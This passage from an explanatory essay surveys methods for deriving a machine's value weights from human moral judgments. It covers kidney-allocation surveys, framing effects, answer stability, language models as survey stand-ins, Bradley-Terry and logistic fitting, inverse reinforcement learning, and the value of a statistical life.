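3. Show the edited list to new respondents, and sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial ones.
4. Construct pairs of patients whose features pull in different directions, and ask who should get the kidney.
5. Fit a model to each person's choices, and test it on choices that the fitting left out.
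6. Adjust the model to predict what that person would choose if informed, unconfused and impartial.

In early surveys, the vast majority of respondents said that race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not matter. Almost all wanted urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success to count. Respondents disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents. The researchers turn to the conflicts in step 4 because people seem better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count.

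Researchers could measure the effect of ignorance by giving respondents different amounts of information and seeing whether their choices change. They could look for confusion by varying the number of features in a comparison, for example three, six or nine. If a feature carries great weight only when there are nine, the respondent may have been overwhelmed. They could reduce bias by hiding the features that respondents themselves call irrelevant. Other features can still reveal the hidden ones, as postal codes do with race and wealth, so researchers would also compare how often, say, black and white patients with otherwise similar features receive a kidney.

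Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that none of this imposes an outside standard, because people already criticise one another's moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias. The procedure resembles the extrapolation that Muehlhauser and Helm wanted, but it is more modest and practical, and researchers can at least begin it. They can check the correction for ignorance directly by informing people and asking them again.

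The other corrections are less certain. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that it may be hard to tell confusion from a reasonable sensitivity to context. Suppose a pharmacist gives waiting time a large weight only when she sees a full description of each patient. The description may have confused her, or it may have given her a reason to care about waiting time. The researcher has to decide which, and the model's "corrected" weight depends on that decision. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of their suggestions, and they intend the model's output as advice. If it differs from the surgeon's judgment at three in the morning, he has a reason to reconsider.

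### Framing and large numbers

A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by wording or order when the facts are the same. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most respondents preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When the experimenters described the certain option as one in which 400 people would die, most preferred the gamble.

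A model built only to predict people's choices has to include framing effects. There is little reason for a machine that acts to copy them, since few people would defend their answer by pointing to the wording. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting the judgment that people would make after seeing both versions. That is sensible, though some respondents will presumably remain torn. One should also check that the two versions state the same facts. For example, "the van fails to bring the parcels" and "the van makes the parcels late" imply different baselines, which gives some people a principled reason to answer them differently, even though they may sound like two descriptions of one outcome.

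People are also insensitive to large numbers. When researchers asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the groups named roughly the same sum. They were probably reacting to the image of a dying bird, which is the same however many birds there are.

Suppose pharmacists react to late parcels in this way, and the routine round now has fifty patients. By the original sum, B is worth 50 × 0.2 = 10.0, far more than A's 1.2. A value function fitted to the pharmacists' reactions might put B at only 1.1, so the van would leave fifty people waiting.

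Not every such curve should be corrected into a straight line, though. Some people believe, after reflection, that no number of late parcels should outweigh a serious risk to someone's health, and their answers would look much the same as those of people who failed to register the number. Asking about five and fifty parcels in the same question should help to tell them apart, because people who had merely missed the number can then see it change. In the Moral Machine, where respondents saw both groups of potential victims at once, the preference for saving more lives was the second strongest of the nine measured.

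### Whether people give the same answer twice

Researchers usually ask each person a survey question only once, assuming the answer would be the same a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

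In the second study, people departed from their usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time on the three easy pairs, but 12 to 14 per cent on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people always gave the same answer on all six pairs. Carelessness does not seem to explain this. The survey asked people to confirm every choice, and they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the pairs.

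The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did. The closeness of the patients' scores explains more. When Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to score the patients, people wavered more on the controversial pairs whose scores were close together. We would expect this from someone who applies fairly steady weights with some error. A pharmacist may well contradict herself on a choice like the van's, at 1.2 against 1.0.

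The weights themselves may also change between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. With one standard method, models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on 83 per cent of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 78 per cent. The gap is small partly because the models of different people drew on all of their sessions, which makes them less noisy. Part of the disagreement between sessions also comes from having so few choices to fit, since even simulated judges who followed a fixed rule without error reached only 89 per cent.

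In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more people, eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a question involved more trade-offs.

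Some of the changes looked like more than noise. The participants with the steadiest answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been mentally tired, in which case a machine should follow their earlier answers, or may have been working out what they really thought, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right. When each person had their own model, error rates were 16 percentage points higher for the least steady participants than for the steadiest. For the least steady group, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as they answered more questions.

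Asking people for their reasons is an obvious remedy, but it can change their judgments. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants reversed their view of whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked them why. Another changed their opinion of working hours after deciding that these were a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. For a designer who wants considered judgments, the answers people give after such a discussion are probably the better evidence, though collecting them costs much more than collecting clicks.

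### Language models as stand-ins for people

Asking a language model what people would choose would be far cheaper than asking them. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They wrote 28 life stories, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. The model answered the same questions before the human results were public, so it could not have learned those results from its training text.

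The correlation between two people's choices on the same pair of stories was 0.22, which means that they agreed 61 per cent of the time. The correlation between a person's choices and the model's was 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned before answering, which by the same calculation means that they agreed about 66 or 68 per cent of the time. The model's choice is therefore a better guide to what a stranger would choose than another person's choice is.

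Noise in people's answers helps explain this. When respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 per cent of the time. That figure is closer to the kidney results than it looks, because somebody who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will match themselves on two random occasions about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random 30 per cent of the time and that, with this noise removed, about 80 per cent of them share the majority preference on an average pair. The model identifies that majority preference in an estimated 86 per cent of pairs, or 92 per cent with reasoning. It is therefore a stand-in for the typical American, but a poor substitute for asking a particular pharmacist, because giving it a respondent's age, sex, family situation and attitudes did not meaningfully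 improve its performance.

For a value function, matching people's trade-offs matters more than predicting their choices, and the results on trade-offs are mixed. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated the value of a longer life relative to income, as implied by the answers of people and of GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the value was about 45 per cent higher than people's, a gap that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the value was more than twice people's, although reasoning made it slightly better at predicting choices. A designer who chose between the two methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one whose trade-off was further from people's.

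The model also showed framing effects. The order of the two stories influenced people's answers a little, and it influenced the model that answered directly about five times as strongly, in the opposite direction. All these questions were about which life people wanted for themselves, so a model that predicts those answers well might still do badly at predicting who people think should get a kidney.

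In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers fit any single value function. They gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked how many dollars that user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. Suppose two hotel rooms both cost $200 and, by the model's answers, the user would pay up to $300 for the first and $250 for the second. The second room should then need to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's answer is $90, no pair of values for the rooms can fit all three answers.

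All six models failed the test. Even the best-fitting values differed from the average answers by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. Repeating a question many times averages out random variation, but not a disagreement between two kinds of question.

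Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, and people are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so it is unclear whether the models are any worse than the people they replace. They advise checking a model's judgments against real human ones where possible. That seems wise, though it reduces the savings from using a model. For the pharmacy, the designer might use a model to find useful questions to ask people, such as what level of risk would make most of them hesitate.

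### Whether choices reveal values

The discussion so far has treated a choice as evidence of what someone values. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that the standard notion of preference is inadequate for this because it records which option a person picks and ignores what happens inside the person. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one psychological test, young children get the treats from whichever tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, but this does not show that they prefer fewer treats. Wanting and liking also depend on separate processes in the brain, so people can crave things they do not enjoy.

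A moral survey can partly answer this objection, since it asks who should get the kidney and nobody answering it craves a particular result. The correction procedure deals with some of the remaining mistakes. But neither reply addresses another of Sotala's examples. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court decided that the air was a public highway. Someone who knew only that people favoured unlimited ownership could not have predicted this. They would have needed to know why people cared about owning land, and hence that aeroplanes high overhead did little to threaten it.

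The weight on promises has the same limitation. It was 0.1 when a late parcel meant an afternoon of waiting at home. If the pharmacy installs lockers that customers can open at any hour, a missed delivery time may hardly matter to them, but the program cannot infer that from the weight.

Sotala instead defines values as mental concepts that people have come to associate with reward and that carry a positive or negative feeling. This might explain how values extend to new situations, but he offers it as a preliminary hypothesis, and values defined this way would be much harder to measure than choices. Feelings also change with context. In one of his examples, a person out alone at night starts to dread a familiar and comfortable route. A designer who relied on feelings would still have to decide which ones to trust.

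### Whether popular judgments can be wrong

Kim and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Even a perfect record of what people value is a set of facts about people, and no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what a machine ought to do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. When some users sent it racist messages, it sent racist replies. They argue that better data will not solve the problem, because we need a standard to tell us which data are better, and deriving it from the same data would be circular. One can add the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever they are, but that premise needs a defence.

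They propose deriving a test for each plan of action from ethical principles, which philosophical argument has to justify, and using observation to determine whether the plan passes. For the van, the test under one of their principles, generalisation, might be whether the pharmacy could still achieve its purpose if every pharmacy broke delivery promises whenever a more urgent case came up. A survey could help to establish whether customers would then stop relying on such promises, but not whether generalisation is the right test.

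Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have a partial reply. They claim only that corrected judgments are evidence of what is right, as a careful witness's testimony is evidence of what happened, not that these judgments make an action right. They also doubt that anyone can justify one set of principles over its rivals, and Kim and colleagues do not try to defend theirs in detail. If philosophers disagree about the principles, the designer has to choose among philosophers, which is not obviously better than choosing among survey respondents.

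The reply is weakest against a prejudice so common that hardly anyone regards it as one. The correction procedure removes the biases that people acknowledge, so it would leave that prejudice in place, and the designer would need an independent principle to reject it. The principles can rule out a plan or remove a feature from the list, but they do not determine whether a hospital admission is 20 or 30 times as bad as a late parcel. The designer still has to get that number from people's judgments.

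## Fitting weights to the choices

To get that number, the designer might ask a hundred pharmacists to choose between pairs of outcomes, then use a *random utility model* to turn their choices into weights. The model assumes that a person gives each option a value, adds some random error, and picks the option with the higher total. People therefore choose the more valuable option more often, but not always, and how often they choose it shows how much more valuable it is. A 51 to 49 split among the pharmacists means the options are close in value, while a 99 to 1 split means one is much more valuable.

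### From percentages to values

The two common versions of the model differ only in the shape of the error. In the *logistic* version,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

where *d* is the value of A minus the value of B, and *e* is about 2.718. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Run backwards, the formula is *d* = ln(P / (1 − P)), so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. The Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players, is the same thing in different notation. It gives each option a positive score *s*, and A beats B with probability *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). The two formulas agree if each score is *e* raised to the power of the option's value.

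In the *Gaussian* version, also known as the Thurstone model, the errors follow a bell curve. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, fitted this version separately to each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. They gave the error on each option a variance of one half, so that the difference between two errors has a variance of 1. Then

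P(A over B) = Φ(d)

where Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. A 73 per cent majority now implies a gap of 0.61 instead of 1.0. The logistic version rests on an assumption about errors too. As *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) explains, the economist Daniel McFadden proved in 1973 that it follows if the errors have a particular lopsided distribution.

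Both formulas contain only the difference between the two values. Adding 100 to the value of every option does not change any prediction, so the designer cannot tell from choices alone how good an outcome is in absolute terms. A feature that is the same in both options also cancels out. If every question in the survey involved one broken promise on each side, the designer would learn nothing about the weight of promises.

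### The van's weights

Two questions are enough to recover the weights on admissions and delays. The first asks whether it is better to avert 0.2 admissions (a 20-point risk to one patient) or two half-day delays. Suppose 73 of the hundred pharmacists choose the admissions. The odds are 73 to 27, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.99, or about 1.0. If *h* is the weight per admission and *t* the weight per half-day delay, then

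0.2h − 2t = 1.0

The second question sets the same 0.2 admissions against twelve half-day delays, and this time the pharmacists split evenly, so the gap is zero:

0.2h − 12t = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 10*t* = 1.0, so *t* is 0.1. Then 0.2*h* = 1.2, so *h* is 6.0, and one admission counts as much as 60 half-day delays. Finding the weight of a promise requires a separate question. If the pharmacists split evenly between keeping one promise and averting one half-day delay, a promise is also worth 0.1.

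These are the weights from the original sum, in which A was worth 1.2 and B 1.0. The gap of 0.2 implies that 55 per cent of pharmacists would choose A and send the van to the first patient. The designer can check this by asking pharmacists which they would choose. If 80 per cent chose A, the sum would be missing something.

With the Gaussian version, the same answers give weights of about 3.7 and 0.06. The exchange rate is still 60, and the prediction for the van is still 55 per cent. The size of the weights means little on its own, because it depends on which version is used and on how consistently people answer. If 88 pharmacists had chosen the admissions in the first question, and the second had still split evenly, the logistic weights would be 12.0 and 0.2. Admissions would matter no more relative to delays than before, but the answers would contain less error.

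The 73 per cent is also ambiguous. Every pharmacist may lean towards averting the admissions without being certain, or 73 of them may be certain and the other 27 equally certain of the opposite. In the second case, the gap of 1.0 describes how the panel is divided but not the values of anyone on it. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to ask each person several related questions.

When there are more questions than weights, usually no set of weights reproduces every percentage exactly. The standard solution is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make the observed choices most probable. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patients. People choose the first over the second 63 per cent of the time, the first over the third 72 per cent, and the second over the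 third 58 per cent. The best Bradley-Terry scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 per cent. The fit is close but not exact because only the ratios between the scores matter, which leaves two free numbers to match three percentages.

### Few answers from each person

Fitting a separate model to each person requires many answers from that person. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated groups of 20 voters, giving each voter known weights on ten features. After 30 choices per voter, the fitted weights led to the same group decision among five options as the true weights did 84 per cent of the time. After 100 choices, this rose to 92 per cent. Visitors to the Moral Machine made only about 14 choices each, and the model fitted to their choices had 23 features.

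One remedy is to pool many people's choices. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model with 24 weights to the Moral Machine choices of each of the 137 countries with at least 1,000 complete scenarios. This provides plenty of data, but it treats everyone in a country as having the same weights.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, estimate individual and group weights together. They first translate the characters in each dilemma into 18 more abstract features, such as "old" or "doctor", so an elderly man and an elderly woman both count towards "old". The value of an outcome is a weighted sum of these features, and the logistic formula turns the difference in value into a probability of swerving. Each person's weights come from a bell curve centred on the group's weights. The model also estimates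 which weights tend to go together. In a culture where people care a lot about infants, for example, they probably also care about pregnant women, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

The model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when that person has given few answers. Suppose pharmacists' weights on admissions average 6.0, with a standard deviation of 1, and one pharmacist's eight answers suggest a weight of 10, with a standard error of 2. Her combined estimate is 6.8. This is sensible if her answers were mostly noise, but if her values really are unusual, the estimate will be too close to the average until she has answered many more questions.

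To test the model, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues took samples of 4 to 128 people from a pool of 10,000, fitted the weights to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones. Two gave everyone the same weights, on either the characters or the abstract features, and the third fitted each person's weights separately. The full model's predictions improved steadily as the sample grew, but the third model's did not, because it didn't use one person's judgments to help predict another's.

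Across 22,451 judgments, Americans took longer over the dilemmas in which the model put the probability of swerving near 50 per cent. The researchers had not used response times to fit the model, so this pattern suggests that the estimated gaps correspond to something people experience as difficulty.

### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets can tie, and Freedman and colleagues used weights from a survey to choose among them.

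The researchers first asked 100 people which features of patients an allocation policy ought to consider. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions, but the instructions had used it as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour got 53 mentions and general health got 44. Dependents got only 18, so the researchers left them out. They then described eight patients by combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs.

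The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0 per cent of these comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer won 6.4 per cent. The Bradley-Terry scores ran from 1 down to 0.003. Taking their logarithms gives each patient a value and shows whether the effects of the features add up. Being 70 instead of 30 lowers a patient's value by 2.2 to 2.7, depending on the other two features. Heavy drinking lowers it by 1.8 to 2.3, and skin cancer by 1.1 to 1.4. One fixed weight per feature would therefore be roughly right here, though three features with two levels each are an easy test.

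Using the scores as weights is more questionable. The second-ranked patient's score of 0.236 does not mean that saving the first is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this the main limitation of the method. They point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the young patient's value to society need not be nine times as high. Similarly, the odds in the van's first question were 2.7 to 1, but the two outcomes were worth 1.2 and 0.2 when measured from the baseline, a ratio of six.

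Freedman and colleagues raise the problem themselves, and their design largely avoids it. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores to choose among the solutions that reach it. The researchers had never asked people to compare different numbers of patients, so they thought it wrong to let the scores decide those comparisons. If the algorithm had maximised the total score instead, one patient of the top type would have outweighed four of the second type (4 × 0.236 = 0.94).

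The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. About 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the weights, but with them, patients of the top type found one nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. Almost all the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those whose patient has blood type O. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the order, the results hardly changed.

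So the order of the patients was almost all that mattered in the kidney exchange. The van's designer also needs to know how much weight to give each outcome relative to the others, which the kidney survey did not try to measure.

### Learning from labelled cases

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) proposes a broader kind of learning. People would judge the actions in a set of moral dilemmas, researchers would describe each action by its morally relevant features, and a program would learn to predict the judgments in new cases. It could output a verdict of right or wrong, a degree of wrongness, or a probability that the action is wrong. A value function needs the degree, which can be low even when the probability is high. Almost everyone agrees that stealing a pen is wrong, for example, so the probability is close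 to 1, but it is not very wrong.

They would like features that apply across many domains, and suggest looking for them in moral psychology, where one theory lists harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some of the relevant features concern the past. In the *trust game*, the first player has $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to the second player, who may return any part of it. If the first player gives up $50 and the second keeps all $150, many people would say the second has wronged the first. They might not object if the players had received the same final amounts by chance, so a value function based only on final amounts would leave out the reason people object.

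Conitzer and colleagues describe an earlier method from game theory that works out how selfish players would act, then changes the second player's preferences so that he wants the first to get back at least what she gave. The result of this analysis could become another feature for the learning program. The van's sum already has a feature that depends on the past, since a promise matters only because someone made it, but betrayal is not as easy to count as promises are.

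Some critics worry that a program trained on human judgments can never be morally better than people. Conitzer and colleagues reply that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes, and that a fitted model can disagree with some of the labels it was trained on. Neither effect would remove prejudices that nearly everyone shares.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* does not need a survey. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a number, called the reward, to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward a person is pursuing from how they act. The first methods looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. The approach that has mostly replaced them applies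 the logistic model to whole sequences of actions, assuming that people choose a sequence with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on that assumption. The paper separates a person's reward, or what they want, from their *planner*, the process that turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. The paper proves that even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

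Suppose the pharmacy's van always does the routine round first, which several explanations would fit. The staff may care more about parcels than about admissions and plan well. They may care more about admissions but give in to whoever telephones. They may also want every patient to suffer but plan so badly that they deliver medicine instead.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. In the second, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly. In the third, the person wants the opposite and always picks the worst option by their own standards. Reversing both the reward and the planner also turns any sensible explanation into another that is hardly any longer. In the van example,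 one can give admissions averted a weight of −6.0, give delays averted and promises kept −0.1 each, and assume that pharmacists tend to choose the option of *lower* value. Every prediction stays the same, including the 55 per cent.

They also argue that the sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture, but the mirror image is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

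As a solution, they suggest adding *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these. The logistic model already makes a strong normative assumption, which is that errors are random and people choose the better option more often. If people err systematically, as they may when they fail to register large numbers, the model will treat the error as part of their values. Another such assumption is that people are right when they say they made a mistake.

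This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because people constantly make assumptions of this kind about one another and often agree on them. No one seriously believes, for example, that pharmacists are trying to make people ill. The result matters more where the interpretation is open to dispute. The designer has to decide whether the staff value quiet telephones or merely give in to pressure, because even ten more years of dispatch records would not show which is true.

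### Working back from a machine's strategy

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, asks what weights would make a machine's existing strategy the best one available. A person who accepts that strategy acts as if she held those weights. In his example, a self-driving car that learned to drive on quiet roads in the Arizona desert is used in downtown Naples. If the Italian driver accepts how it drives there, she implicitly gives human life a lower weight than the car's designers did.

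The method is easiest to follow for a decision with two options. Suppose a program flags a patient as urgent when a risk score passes some threshold, and that 50 of every 1,000 patients really are urgent. Lowering the threshold slightly would catch one more urgent patient (2 per cent of the 50) and raise 19 more false alarms (2 per cent of the other 950). If the present threshold is the best one, missing an urgent patient must be exactly as bad as 19 false alarms, since otherwise it would pay to move the threshold. In general,

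loss per false alarm / loss per missed case = slope × (share urgent / share not urgent)

The slope is the change in the proportion of urgent patients flagged, divided by the change in the proportion of other patients flagged. Here the slope is 1, and the ratio is 50/950, or 1/19. A pharmacist who thinks that missing an urgent patient is as bad as 60 false alarms should ask for a lower threshold.

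For a continuous choice such as a car's speed, the method compares how quickly different risks change. If driving 1 km/h faster raises the risk of an accident by 0.1 percentage points and lowers the risk of being late by 2 points, the present speed is optimal only if an accident counts 20 times as much as lateness. For a whole journey, Bontempi's final formula adds up the ratios of these changes at each moment. But the condition he derives it from requires adding up the changes in each risk first and then dividing the totals, which can give a very different answer.

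Bontempi tested the method only in simulations. For the two-option case, he created 20 agents with known loss ratios and recovered those ratios from their behaviour. But these agents were in fact minimising a loss. If somebody chose the threshold in a real program because it was a round number, the method will still return a set of weights that nobody held. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, because the method assumes a perfect planner. A user may also accept a machine because she has no alternative, or because she has not noticed what it does. It therefore seems safer to ask her about the implied weights, for example whether she would accept 19 false alarms to avoid missing one patient.

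### Checking the fit

The usual check on fitted weights is *held-out accuracy*, the share of choices left out of the fitting that the model predicts correctly. It should be compared with the highest accuracy possible. If pharmacists split 55 to 45 over the van, even perfect weights will predict only 55 per cent of their choices. Accuracy also depends only on which option the model favours, so weights of 600 and 10 would score the same as 6.0 and 0.1. A designer should therefore also check that options the model gives a 55 per cent chance are chosen about 55 per cent of the time.

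*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared models on about 15 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians, fitting each model to 80 per cent of the data and testing it on the rest. A logistic model that added up the values of the characters on each side predicted 71.9 per cent of decisions correctly. Adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 75.6 per cent. A neural network, a flexible model with thousands of adjustable numbers and no moral theory built in, reached 76.8 per cent. Someone who already knew the majority's answer to every dilemma, and always predicted it, would have scored 80.4 per cent.

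By these figures the logistic model, with only 22 weights, was nearly as good as it could get. Yet it was badly wrong about one kind of dilemma, in which the car could either stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In the five cases where it differed most from the neural network, it predicted that 64 to 75 per cent of respondents would kill the person, but only 20 to 37 per cent did. The penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal, so a car that acted on these weights would kill the person.

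Agrawal and colleagues fixed this by adding a feature for choices between humans and animals, along with five others of the same kind. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 76.0 per cent, so a moral error that most people would find shocking had lowered the model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Three more rounds of additions brought accuracy to 76.8 per cent, level with the neural network.

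Agrawal and colleagues looked for the model's errors by comparing it with the neural network, because the largest mismatches with the raw data were often noise. In one dilemma, for example, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents had apparently chosen to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas 11 to 26 per cent did so.

The search also found that the model predicted choices better when criminals lost the protection that other humans had against animals. In a follow-up experiment, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other people. A designer who cared only about accuracy would build this difference into the car, but others might prefer to leave it out.

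A model can also predict well by using the wrong feature. The people in Freedman and colleagues' survey strongly preferred the 30-year-old to the 70-year-old. They may have valued youth, or the extra years of life that a transplant would bring. The survey didn't separate the two, so a model using either would predict the held-out answers equally well, but the two models would make different predictions about a 30-year-old with only a few years to live. Held-out choices come from the same survey as the fitted ones, so they have the same gaps. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the Moral Machine contains no information about probabilities or degrees of harm, so even a model that predicted its choices perfectly could not show how to weigh a 20-point risk.

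The weighted sum may be the wrong way to combine even the right features. According to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers have modelled moral judgment with rules, utilities and reinforcement learning, but they agree little on which suits it best. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses individuals' choices about kidney patients to fit models meant to follow the steps of each person's reasoning. It reports that these models are highly accurate and give more insight into how people decide than logistic models or decision trees.

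The difference matters most outside the range of the survey. A pharmacist might always serve the patient at greatest risk, and count parcels only when the risks are nearly equal. If the survey's routine rounds never had more than five parcels, a weighted sum could predict all her choices. With two hundred parcels waiting, the routine round would have the higher weighted sum, but she would still send the van to the patient at greatest risk.

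## Using money as the common scale

People trade safety and time for money, and these trades, like surveys and dispatch records, are evidence of how they weigh one good against another. Governments have turned the trades into official prices. If averting an admission is worth $12,000 and averting a half-day delay is worth $200, one admission counts as much as 60 delays, the same exchange rate as in the pharmacists' answers. A designer could look up prices instead of fitting weights, as long as the prices measure the values the machine needs.

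### The value of a statistical life

Suppose workers accept an added 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,000 in pay. Among 10,000 such workers, we expect one more death a year, and together they receive an extra $10 million. Economists call this sum, which equals the payment to each worker divided by the added risk, the *value of a statistical life*.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea from the buyer's side in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. In its example, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, which again comes to $10 million for preventing one expected death. The EPA warns that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Most people would presumably give everything they owned to avoid certain death, and many would not accept it for any sum.

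The price put on a life applies only to small risks. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would pay $5,000 to remove a risk five times as large, but notes that this no longer holds once the payment is a substantial part of a year's income. At $10 million per life, removing a 1-in-100 risk would cost $100,000, which most people could not pay.

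Most official figures come from studies of how much more employers pay for riskier jobs. This evidence is hard to interpret because workers differ from one another. Following the same worker from one job to another removes some of those differences, but workers may still misjudge the risks. Surveys can describe the risks exactly, but the Department of Transportation notes that respondents often don't offer proportionally more for larger reductions in risk. The case of the birds in the oil ponds is similar.

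An agency also uses judgment in choosing its studies. For its 2013 figure, the department identified 15 wage studies that used a census of fatal workplace injuries, and averaged nine of them to get $9.14 million. It excluded two, with estimates of $21.65 million and $36.17 million, as implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. Journals may also favour some results over others. *Best estimate selection bias in the value of a statistical life* reports that the first corrections for this bias reduced the estimates substantially, though later work with better data on deaths came closer to the agencies' figures.

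The Department of Transportation still uses its 2013 method, updated for prices and incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, a figure in effect since 20 March 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reached nearly the same number from a different review of the literature. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for risks in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million.

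### Years of healthy life

The van's first patient risks a hospital stay, not death, so the designer also needs a price for illness. Health economists use the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which multiplies years of life by a score for health-related quality of life. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0, so two years at a score of 0.5 make one QALY.

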